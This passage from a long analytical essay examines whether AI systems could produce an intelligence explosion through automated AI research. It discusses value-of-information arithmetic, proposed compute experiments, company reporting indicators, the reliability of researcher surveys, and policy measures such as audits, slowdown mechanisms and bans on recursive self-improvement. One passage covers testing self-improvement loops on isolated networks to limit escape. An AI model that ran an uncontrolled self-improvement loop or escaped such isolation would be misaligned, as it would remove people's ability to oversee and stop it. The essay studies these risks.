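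MacAskill and Moorhouse think other work can wait. They see little point, for example, in putting much more effort into searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. Some people would go further and leave every problem except the control of AI for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve. The reply is that some of these problems would arise before superintelligence exists. A group that used less advanced AI to seize a country would also control any superintelligence the country later built, so nobody else could use it to undo the coup.

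MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for an intelligence explosion before they are certain it will happen, just as they have to buy home insurance before they see signs of a fire. The comparison supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Insurers can set a price because they know how often houses burn down, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor chose insurance as their example of a sound estimate, but nobody can calculate a fair price for protection against an intelligence explosion.

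Thorstad has a good reply to the claim of urgency, provided the explosion is a long way off. Later generations would know more, have more money and perhaps have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, so it could make sense to leave the work to them. His argument was more persuasive in 2013, when AI systems did hardly any measurable research. Extrapolating from recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. Even if this happens ten years later than they expect, many of today's researchers will still be working, so they could not leave the work to a later generation.

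Waiting has already made one kind of evidence harder to collect. METR's randomised trials had become unreliable by early 2026, partly because so many developers refused to work without AI. Anyone who puts off such a trial until an explosion looks imminent may find no participants willing to work without it. The same could happen to other comparisons between human and automated research. This is a direct reason to collect data now, and it is a narrower but better supported claim than the one Chan and colleagues make about government action.

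### What else the money could do

Thorstad's most practical objection is that money and attention could go to problems backed by better evidence. In his paper he mentions biased algorithms, AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and disruption to jobs. He told Haimes he is also concerned about military uses of AI and foreign governments stealing information. In his view, worries about extinction have taken over the term "AI safety", which makes it harder for people working on these other dangers to get funding.

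He also compares the research with saving lives directly. Charities can save a life for about $5,000, and by his account more than a million people die each year of preventable tropical diseases. At that price, a $10 million research grant has to do as much good as saving 2,000 people. Thorstad directs this argument especially at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each extra dollar. The movement used to focus much more on global health, and he says it has since moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety.

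The figure of billions looks too high, since Haimes put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million. Most of that came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which spent roughly twice as much on global health and wellbeing as on AI safety. Only part of the $180 million went to work connected with an intelligence explosion. Private investment in AI that year was more than 800 times the AI safety total. Still, that comparison doesn't answer Thorstad's argument, because a donor choosing between a research institute and malaria nets has no control over what technology companies spend.

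The research displaces different things depending on who pays for it. A donor who funds it instead of buying malaria nets gives up the lives those nets would have saved. An AI company that records how long its training runs take, or how it divides its computing power, isn't taking money from malaria prevention. Companies already hold much of the missing evidence in records of this kind, and publishing it would cost little compared with the research that produced it. Publication might reveal some commercial secrets and might help competitors go faster. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against large charitable grants for speculative work than against asking companies for better data.

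### How much research the argument supports

High stakes are a reason to look for evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but they aren't evidence that it will. A fire in a chemical plant would do more damage than one in a garden shed, though that doesn't make it more likely.

The four premises don't justify unlimited spending either. Much the same argument applies to pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and they can't all come first in a budget. The first few researchers on a neglected question are also likely to learn more than the next thousand. In 2013, Yudkowsky's institute was willing to pay for work on the intelligence explosion only if there was enough hope of "real answers we didn't already know" to justify the cost. Yudkowsky applied this condition even though he believed in the hypothesis and thought the future of the visible universe might depend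 on it.

The argument is strongest for work that is cheap, that would be useful even without an explosion, or that will be harder to do later. Slowing or halting AI development, which Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to do, needs a separate justification because society would lose far more from it if the hypothesis were false. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 1% can consistently fund a few teams to measure how AI research is changing. Even someone who puts it at 50% should turn down a study whose results nobody could use.

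## Which questions research could answer, and what the answers would be worth

Research helps a decision-maker only if its results could change a decision. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, and it depends heavily on what people already believe.

### When an answer is worth paying for

Suppose an unprepared country would lose 100 in an intelligence explosion. Preparing costs 10, whether or not the explosion happens, and cuts the loss to 40. If the probability of an explosion is p, the expected cost is 100p without preparation and 10 + 40p with it, so preparing is worthwhile when p is above 1/6.

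If the probability of an explosion is 0.1, the country does better not to prepare, and its expected cost is 10. If it could find out for certain beforehand whether an explosion was coming, it would prepare only when one was. It would then pay 50 with a probability of 0.1 and nothing otherwise, for an expected cost of 5. The perfect answer is therefore worth 5, the difference between the two expected costs.

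Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study is right 80% of the time, whether or not an explosion is coming. If the probability of an explosion is 10% before the study, the study predicts one in 26% of cases, and most of these are false alarms. But a positive result raises the probability to 31%, which is enough to make preparing worthwhile, while a negative result lowers it to under 3%. The country's expected cost falls from 10 to 7.8, so the study is worth 2.2.

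| Probability of an explosion | Best choice without research | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the 80% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | don't prepare | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | don't prepare | 5 | 2.2 |
| 1/6 | either | 8.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | prepare | 5 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the two choices are equally good. For someone who starts with a probability of 1%, the imperfect study is worth nothing, because a positive result raises the probability to only about 4%, which is still too low to justify preparing. It is also worth nothing to someone who starts at 50%, because a negative result leaves the probability at 20% and preparing is still the better choice. The study is useful only to people who start between about 5% and 44%, so a firm sceptic and a firm believer could both sensibly decline to fund it.

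Precautions that cost less are justified at lower probabilities. If preparing cost 1 instead of 10, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1/60. A country that put the probability at 0.1 should then prepare at once, because its estimate would stay above that threshold even if the study's result were negative. Research is more valuable for costly measures, such as slowing AI development, that would be a serious mistake if the hypothesis were false.

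A study's results may also come too late to help, for example if the study takes six years and preparations take five. And if preparing cost 10 but only reduced the loss from 100 to 95, it would not be worthwhile even if an explosion were certain, so learning whether one was coming would not change the decision.

### Yudkowsky's three steps

Yudkowsky applied the same test to his own work in 2013. He already thought an explosion likely, so he expected little personal benefit from a formal model that confirmed his view. A model that showed he was wrong would have been extremely valuable, because he would have changed his plans, but he thought that result unlikely.

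His proposed research programme has three steps. In the first, a researcher restates one person's position as growth curves, specifying the inputs, the outputs and which historical facts rule out which curves. For example, someone who thinks that each equal gain in intelligence takes an exponentially larger brain would have to explain the size difference between human and chimpanzee brains.

In the second step, researchers put the rival positions into a common model and make a large table of assumptions, the outcomes they lead to, and the historical observations that cause problems for them. They don't yet try to decide who is right.

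In the third step, researchers start with a wide range of possible curves, give the simpler ones a higher prior probability, and update on the historical record. They can then calculate the probability of an explosion and change or delete parts of the model to see how much that probability changes.

Yudkowsky thought the whole programme would take at least a PhD thesis. He hoped for yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions, and pointed out that macroeconomists have many formal models and still disagree. He expected the main benefit to be making people write down assumptions they had kept in their heads.

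Researchers have made good progress on the first step. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a simulation that starts after AI has taken over AI research. The simulation assumes that half of recent progress came from software, that compute stays constant, and that research labour rises in proportion to software quality. A critic can reject any of these assumptions and see how the result changes.

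Cunningham and colleagues come closest to the second step. They draw each theory as a diagram whose arrows show how strongly one quantity affects another. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 1.2%. Multiplying the two gives the loop a strength of 0.6. Past discoveries also affect the search directly, and if that effect is 0.3, the total is 0.9. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the total is above 1. In such a diagram, someone who expects a compute shortage and someone who thinks AI lacks research judgement both predict that the same arrow will weaken.

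Nobody seems to have produced Yudkowsky's table of awkward historical observations, and the third step has barely begun. Yudkowsky wanted a range of models wide enough that one of them was probably close to the truth. Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian statistics, but only to estimate the returns to research effort within one model. They warn that this model may not describe an intelligence explosion at all, and more data on its parameters wouldn't show whether it does.

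### Which questions seemed answerable

Yudkowsky also sorted the questions by whether research was likely to answer them. He thought research had a reasonable chance of showing how fast AI would improve itself around human level. That speed would determine whether people had time to react after human-level AI appeared. He also hoped to learn whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, since smooth growth would make a slowly improving system less worrying.

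Yudkowsky thought the date of an intelligence explosion was among the questions that would be useful to answer but probably couldn't be. The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried to predict human-level AI by estimating the computing power of the brain and extrapolating Moore's law. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, several years earlier than he expected, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Even if hardware were all that mattered, nobody knew how much was enough, and as Yudkowsky put it, "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number". His median date and the researcher Carl Shulman's were 45 years apart, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

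He was also pessimistic about finding the best warning sign of an explosion, and about comparing the value of smarter researchers with that of a thousand times more compute. He was probably too pessimistic about the comparison. Whitfill and Wu have since used AI companies' spending records to study a similar question, though they got opposite answers from the same records. Researchers have also begun to measure the pace of progress as AI takes over more of the work, which makes the question about speed near human level easier to study. The date of any explosion is still highly uncertain.

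If someone had shown convincingly that a question can't be answered, Yudkowsky would have counted that as a result. Such a finding would give people a reason to prepare for several outcomes instead of betting on one.

### Experiments on compute and data

Some measurements are more useful than others because they could move an estimate across a threshold. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96 for the returns to research effort at OpenAI is just below the threshold of 1, and it assumes that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. *From AGI to ASI* cites another estimate of about sixfold, which would raise the returns to about 1.6 in the same formula.

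The two figures no longer look decisive after Ho and Whitfill's reduction for a fixed stock of chips, which lowers them to 0.3 and 0.5. Efficiency would then have to grow more than thirtyfold a year for the returns to reach 1. A better measurement of efficiency is therefore unlikely to change the mind of anyone who accepts the reduction, so finding out how far compute limits research should come first.

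Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many software improvements each finds. Company records are weaker evidence, because a team with more chips may also have better staff or an easier problem. Random assignment removes such differences on average. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, the shortage of chips would be a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion.

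Researchers would also have to check that the discoveries work in larger models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated search that kept 20 of about 700 attempted changes. Those 20 cut training time by 11% and also worked in a model twice as deep. But frontier models are far larger still, and only a few companies can afford a training run to test a discovery at that scale.

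Ho and Whitfill's other main proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. An experimenter could train four models with the same compute, one for each pairing of an old or new algorithm with an old or new dataset. If the old algorithm did almost as well as the new one when both were trained on the new data, people would have overestimated how much algorithms had improved. Ho and Whitfill think that result would make a software intelligence explosion less likely.

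They don't expect experiments to settle the whole question, since researchers might still put the results into a flawed model. One reader of the article thought it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning. That would help predict whether AI can take over the research. The experiments on compute are about what would happen afterwards, so neither kind of study can replace the other.

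### Indicators and the figures companies hold

Companies could begin collecting other evidence without running new experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to compute, the time researchers spend checking AI's work, and the list of actions AI may take without human approval.

Each indicator can mislead. As AI takes over research tasks, companies might need fewer researchers, or they might hire more because people become more valuable while some of the work still depends on them. The compute needed to reach a given score can fall without the best achievable score rising. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the indicators together.

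Most of the 14 metrics track automation or oversight, neither of which shows that progress is accelerating. Three would be especially useful together: the yearly gain in compute efficiency, the number of researchers, and how the company divides its compute. Ho and Whitfill had to piece together similar figures from public sources. A company that recorded all three regularly could estimate its own returns to research effort and see whether they were falling.

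*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody has said what value of these indicators would mean too much risk. A company might report that AI does 40% of its research, then 60%, then 80%, without anyone knowing when to act. The reports would still help researchers, but they would be much more useful for decisions if the company or a regulator had decided beforehand how to respond. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace is at least definite.

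According to Cunningham and colleagues, the three largest gaps in the data are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided, and how much AI contributes directly to research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research helps fill the third gap. Anthropic released that estimate voluntarily, as it did *When AI builds itself*, the June post with the figures on code. METR researchers welcomed such releases but said companies could publish much more.

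Toner and colleagues explain that voluntary data are patchy because companies have little reason to spend money collecting them, some of the figures would help competitors, and a company may publish only what supports the story it tells investors. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports to officials and independent auditors.

Some participants at the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government said companies were willing to share information informally. Strict rules could make them more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more control. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide figures. Published totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single company, so officials or auditors would need to see each company's figures.

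### Whether early evidence could separate the rival views

More data may not bring agreement. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways, four of which their report describes.

| Picture | AI's share of the research | Pace of progress | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | approaches 100% | keeps accelerating | almost none |
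| Fizzle | keeps rising | levels off early | less and less |
| Amdahl's law | stops rising at certain tasks | limited by those tasks | the tasks AI can't do |
| Expanding pie | high on existing tasks | possibly very fast | new kinds of task |

Amdahl's law is the principle behind Thorstad's bottleneck argument. In the "expanding pie" picture, people keep finding new work that AI can't yet do.

All four are compatible with AI doing more of the research and making it somewhat faster. Both sides can also explain away unwelcome evidence. At the time of the 2025 workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and others could reply that the models only needed better software tools. Similarly, some people see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while others think AI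 is only finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

These replies are reasonable, but anyone can keep making them indefinitely. It would help if each side made predictions. Someone who blames poor tools could say how well models should perform with better ones, and by when. A sceptic could name research tasks that AI will still fail at in two years. A series of wrong predictions would make a theory much harder to defend, though a single one wouldn't refute it.

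If AI's share kept rising while progress slowed despite steady compute, that would favour a fizzle over an explosion. A regular record of how researchers spend their time could help to distinguish the Amdahl picture from the expanding pie. If the same few tasks took up more and more of that time, that would support the Amdahl picture, whereas a steady supply of new tasks would support the expanding pie.

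Toner and colleagues also rank research skills in ascending order: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. The time AI takes to master each skill might help to predict when it will master the last. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting strategy. METR's November tests, in which models tried and failed to design useful evaluations, are a step towards filling this gap.

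The most informative evidence might still come late, because AI may show little progress on the highest rung until shortly before it can do all the research. A government that needs years to prepare couldn't make much use of evidence that late.

Participants also disagreed about whether AI that is very good at AI research would quickly become good at everything else. Researchers can start testing this now by measuring sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that today's need for huge amounts of data won't stop an explosion, because AI will first develop better algorithms. That argument would look much weaker if sample efficiency barely improved as AI took over more of the research. There might then be a delay between automation inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere,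 which would give governments more time to respond.

### Testing the loop without letting it run away

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to let AI improve AI with as much compute as it can use and see whether progress keeps accelerating. But a positive result would mean the test had caused the intelligence explosion people fear, and they might find out too late to stop it. Yudkowsky remarked that if Fermi had simply kept adding uranium to his reactor in Chicago to see what happened, students there would have been harmed.

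Recording what companies already do is much safer, because they are running part of the loop for commercial reasons and better records add little danger. *From AGI to ASI* calls tracking such indicators a relatively modest measure that might bring disproportionate benefits. The records could show whether AI's contribution is growing and which shortages are slowing the work. Causes would be harder to identify, because companies change their models, staff and compute at the same time.

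Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. A laboratory could also randomly give some teams an older model for a few weeks. This would measure how much a better model speeds up research, which METR researchers consider the most uncertain link in the loop. The experiment would not require building a more capable model.

Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 9% now and 15% for a self-sustaining acceleration. If those rates held over ten points, a team with the better model would be about 2.4 times as productive as one with the older model in the first case, and 4 times in the second. An experiment might be able to distinguish these cases if the researchers could agree on how to measure productivity. Staff might also object less to using an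 older model than to working with no AI at all.

Researchers can run the self-improvement loop on small models, with a fixed amount of compute and a set number of rounds. They would measure whether each generation was better than the last at improving its successor, and stop at a limit agreed beforehand. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some tests of automated research systems to take place on networks with no outside connection. Isolation makes it harder for a system to escape or for anyone to steal it, but other developers could still learn from the results how to build a stronger loop.

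A small self-improvement loop that stalled would be only weak evidence that a large one would stall, because the small model might be too limited to do good research. Gains that kept growing would be a stronger warning, but they might still stop at a larger scale. AI researchers have no theory as reliable as Fermi's for predicting a large system's behavior from tests on small ones.

Safe tests might show that the next generation of AI will speed up research more than the last one did, and that the supply of chips won't soon prevent this, but they can't show how many generations the acceleration would last. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the returns to research effort must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how capable AI would be by then. Governments can prepare for research becoming ten times as fast without knowing this, but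 they would need to know much more before relying on an explosion to stop at a safe level.

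## The objection to treating an immature field as established science

Nobody yet knows how far an acceleration of AI research would go, so governments that act on the possibility will rely on incomplete results. Critics object that people already treat those results as more reliable than they are.

An immature field lacks agreed measures, methods and tests, so it can produce precise figures before it produces reliable ones. For example, economists have put the returns to research effort at 1.4, but Ho and Whitfill got a third of that once they allowed for a fixed stock of chips. A minister who hears only the first figure may assume that other economists could check it and would get something close. Most of the relevant data also belong to companies that profit from excitement about AI. On this view, neither researchers presenting their conclusions nor officials defending their plans should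 claim the authority of established science.

Thorstad argued that the case for an intelligence explosion is weak. The objection to treating the field as established science is about whether outsiders can check that case, so it would stand even if the case were strong. On this view, people can study the hypothesis but should not yet accept it.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, bases the objection on the historical record. He writes that in the sixty years since Good's paper, nobody had observed a machine improving itself in a sustained and open-ended way. In experiments designed to produce this, modest gains levelled off after a round or two. Human researchers thought of every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and people chose the goals even when models learned by playing against themselves.

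El Louadi of the University of Tunis classes job losses, biased systems and the concentration of computing power as observable dangers of AI, and self-improvement and misaligned superintelligence as speculative ones. He thinks attention to the speculative dangers diverts money and policy effort from the observable ones and lets the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety.

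The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they sound, because for nearly all of that time AI did hardly any AI research. The absence of an explosion counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made one likely by now. Suppose someone initially gives the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that if it were true, there was a 90% chance of an explosion by 2025. Seeing none should lower their confidence in the hypothesis to about 9%. If they thought the chance of an explosion by 2025 was only 5%, their confidence should fall to about 49%. Hardly anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously expected an explosion before AI could do a researcher's job.

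El Louadi's charts give his argument little support. One compares predictions of an explosion with an "observed" line of smooth progress. He calculated that line by applying a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves with compute, to the growth in training compute. The formula is smooth, so the line would have been smooth however AI had actually progressed. His other chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already at around 90%, so there was little room for further gains.

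His conclusion also changes. He first calls an intelligence explosion an "elegant theoretical possibility" that nobody has observed, which is fair. A few paragraphs later he describes his charts as "fundamentally refuting the core mechanism".

When he finished the paper on 30 November 2025, he saw no sign of progress speeding up. METR later found a period of faster progress at Anthropic, but it began around October 2025, too late to show in his data. He also called the models of the time narrow. In September 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that carry a million dollars each. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

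Two of El Louadi's claims have held up. Nobody has shown a self-improvement loop that sustains itself, and people still supply most of the important ideas in AI research.

### An examiner with ties to the industry

Salvaggio makes a narrower complaint about METR's assessment of Anthropic, the best of the new evidence. He describes METR as independent but with "close ties to the industry it monitors", and notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and then withheld the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic was also about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR published the assessment on 5 November, two weeks before trading was due to begin.

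Readers can't rule out that these circumstances affected the result, though the direction isn't obvious. News of faster progress may please investors, but it is awkward for a company that may have crossed a threshold in its own safety rules.

The redactions do more harm than the ties. If METR could publish all its data, a hostile economist could redo the analysis, and it would hardly matter who commissioned it. Because METR can't, outsiders have to trust its judgement on the most important points, so its independence matters a great deal.

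Salvaggio also objects that benchmarks cover only problems that fit on a test, usually those with answers a computer can check. Companies train their models on this kind of problem. He accepts that the gains are real but doubts that they extend to choosing hypotheses or noticing that an approach has failed. He argues that every self-improvement loop depends on some automatic signal to replace human judgement, and that AI can't yet produce equally good signals for every part of the work. METR is also unsure how far its estimate applies to work without clear answers, so he and METR are closer on this point than his tone suggests.

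### Grading the field in late 2026

Sandberg found almost no models of an intelligence explosion in 2010. The field has advanced considerably since then, but it still falls well short of the ordinary standards of a science.

| Requirement | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measures | fair | one definition of research productivity that every company uses |
| Peer review | weak | strangers re-deriving the main estimates |
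| Experiments | weak | trials that assign compute or models at random |
| Access to data | poor, improving | required reports to auditors |
| Independent funding | poor | evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay |

Measures get the best grade because researchers can now compare the length of tasks that models complete, or the time an automated laboratory saves. They agree much less about what such results mean, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records, what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical developments. More than a year later, Conitzer (2026) argued in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would probably lead.

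Most of the relevant papers are preprints or institute reports, and the field is so small that they are not independent of one another. Chan and colleagues take much of their evidence about an explosion from four studies: Ho and Whitfill's estimates, Whitfill and Wu's work on compute, Cunningham and colleagues' model, and Davidson and colleagues' network model. Parker Whitfill co-wrote the first three. Tom Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the network model, are also co-authors of Chan and colleagues' paper. To his credit, Whitfill has published results that point in opposite directions, but that does not replace an unconnected group getting the same answer.

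The field is weak on experiments because the most useful ones, such as giving researchers random amounts of compute, have only been proposed. METR's randomised trials had also become unreliable. Access to data improved during 2026, but only because companies chose to publish. Chan and colleagues say that existing disclosure rules either don't properly cover the AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures to report.

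Independence is hard to judge from outside. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, four of whom disclose an affiliation with OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic. The larger problem is that evaluators need a company's permission to see anything, and the company may refuse it next time if they annoy it.

These grades apply to the field as a whole, and individual results can deserve higher or lower ones. The finding that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic rests on a simple count that an auditor could check in a day, while an estimate of how fast AI would improve after full automation depends on everything in the table.

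### Asking the researchers

When measurements are scarce, the opinions of the people who build the technology are a tempting substitute. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the equivalent date was 2060.

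The survey answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked nearly the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and they gave 2116 as the date. Respondents put machines that beat people at every task 17 years away if they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away if they were asked for probabilities in fixed years. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three.

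According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, each participant got one of three questions about the intelligence explosion. In one, participants estimated how likely it was that an argument was "about right". The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could change the pace of technological progress within five years. A researcher who believed in the loop but expected it to take eight years could have rated the argument likely or unlikely.

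Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. If they were right, multiplying researchers without adding chips, as in the software version of the hypothesis, would help less than advocates hope. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. They also warned that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting, and cautioned against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth.

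Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how a survey had framed its question about human extinction. Half of the respondents had put the probability at 5% or more. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought that asking for such probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked an open question about what one thing worried respondents most about AI. They analysed surveys from 4,260 people, and only 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk, well behind both malicious use and misinformation.

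The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% to counter the emphasis on speculative dangers. It does correct the impression that most researchers think about little else, but it doesn't measure how large those dangers are. Their final sample was also only about 4% of the people they invited.

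For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion doesn't represent AI researchers in general, because people who study a subject are more likely than average to think it important. Many of the 182 people invited were found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms, through workshops on self-improving models, or through recommendations. The analysis also relied on Claude to help sort the interviewees' positions and on a single researcher to develop the themes.

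Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. Company researchers had watched progress from inside and remembered earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. Some interviewees replied that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too, and one interviewee said that raising the subject in a university risks getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

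*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a trend. In any case, whether to slow down depends on values as well as facts.

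Such surveys can show that an idea has support beyond a fringe and where researchers disagree, but they can't establish the returns to research effort. A vote among the physicists in the room would have added nothing to Fermi's calculation of his multiplication factor. A thousand responses also aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence, because most respondents have read the same few papers. Company staff are a partial exception because they have seen unpublished results. Their opinions give some indication of what those results contain, but it would be better to ask for the results themselves.

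Forecasts of near-term events are more helpful because someone can score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a regular panel that has begun to forecast AI's effect on research, company valuations and hiring. After a few years of scored forecasts, readers will at least know whose expectations about these developments deserve attention.

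Experts can also jointly write down what they think the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by the British government's science department, lists among its authors Davidson, who models intelligence explosions, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust probabilities of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the report in describing highly autonomous self-improvement as uncertain, because AI still has trouble with long and complex tasks. A stated reason is more useful than a percentage because readers can see when the reason has changed. This one has changed somewhat since the report came out, as public models now complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, though they still fail much more often at work without clear answers.

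### What each step takes for granted

The objection limits what people may claim, but it less clearly limits what they may do. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is preliminary and still call for urgent preparation. They argue that ordinary policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so governments should draw up measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. A government can draw up such plans without accepting the hypothesis, but proposals differ greatly in how much they assume.

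| Step | What it presupposes | Cost if no explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | an explosion is possible and companies hold the evidence | staff time, some risk to trade secrets |
| Tools for slowing AI | a slowdown might one day be necessary | technical and diplomatic work, some risk of abuse |
| Anthropic's delay | safety work on the next model is worth a wait | at least six weeks for one company |
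| Ban on recursive self-improvement | the loop is too dangerous to run and a law can define it | anywhere from little to most AI research |
| Sanders-Casar bill | superintelligence is too dangerous to build | the benefits of advanced AI while the pause lasts |

Reporting requires the fewest assumptions, and it would also reduce the ignorance that makes the other choices hard. Chan and colleagues suggest placing outside auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, which they compare to the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal agency that supervises national banks. Such inspectors answer to the public rather than the firm they inspect, which would largely address Salvaggio's complaint about METR. Sceptics can support this too. Field and colleagues found that almost all their interviewees favoured some form of transparency, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits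 that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies say it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow that development deliberately, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Even so, Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

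Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, which may be why forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

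The announcement also describes an experiment more relevant to an explosion, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new generation takes three months, the wait makes each turn of the loop about 16% longer. If generations ever took two weeks, it would halve the pace. The rule therefore slows research only slightly unless something like an explosion begins, though a company under pressure from rivals could drop it just when it started to matter. Conitzer uses game theory to analyze a related decision, whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice.

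The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72% of Democrats, 70% of independent and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. The bill doesn't strictly depend on the explosion hypothesis, because someone who expected superintelligence to come from decades of ordinary research could still want to ban it. But the case for pausing now depends largely on how soon superintelligence might arrive, and the main reasons to think it could arrive within a few years come from the immature research.

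In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. How much such a ban would take for granted depends on how recursive self-improvement is defined. In Ord's broad sense, it already includes programmers using AI to write code for the next AI, so a ban would stop most work at every leading company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI that does much of the work of proposing, testing and adopting successive improvements, with limited human direction. A ban on that would interrupt less of today's research, but officials would have to decide how much work counts as "much" and how much direction counts as limited. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees considered this problem unavoidable, because the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to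 prevent.

### Responsible scepticism

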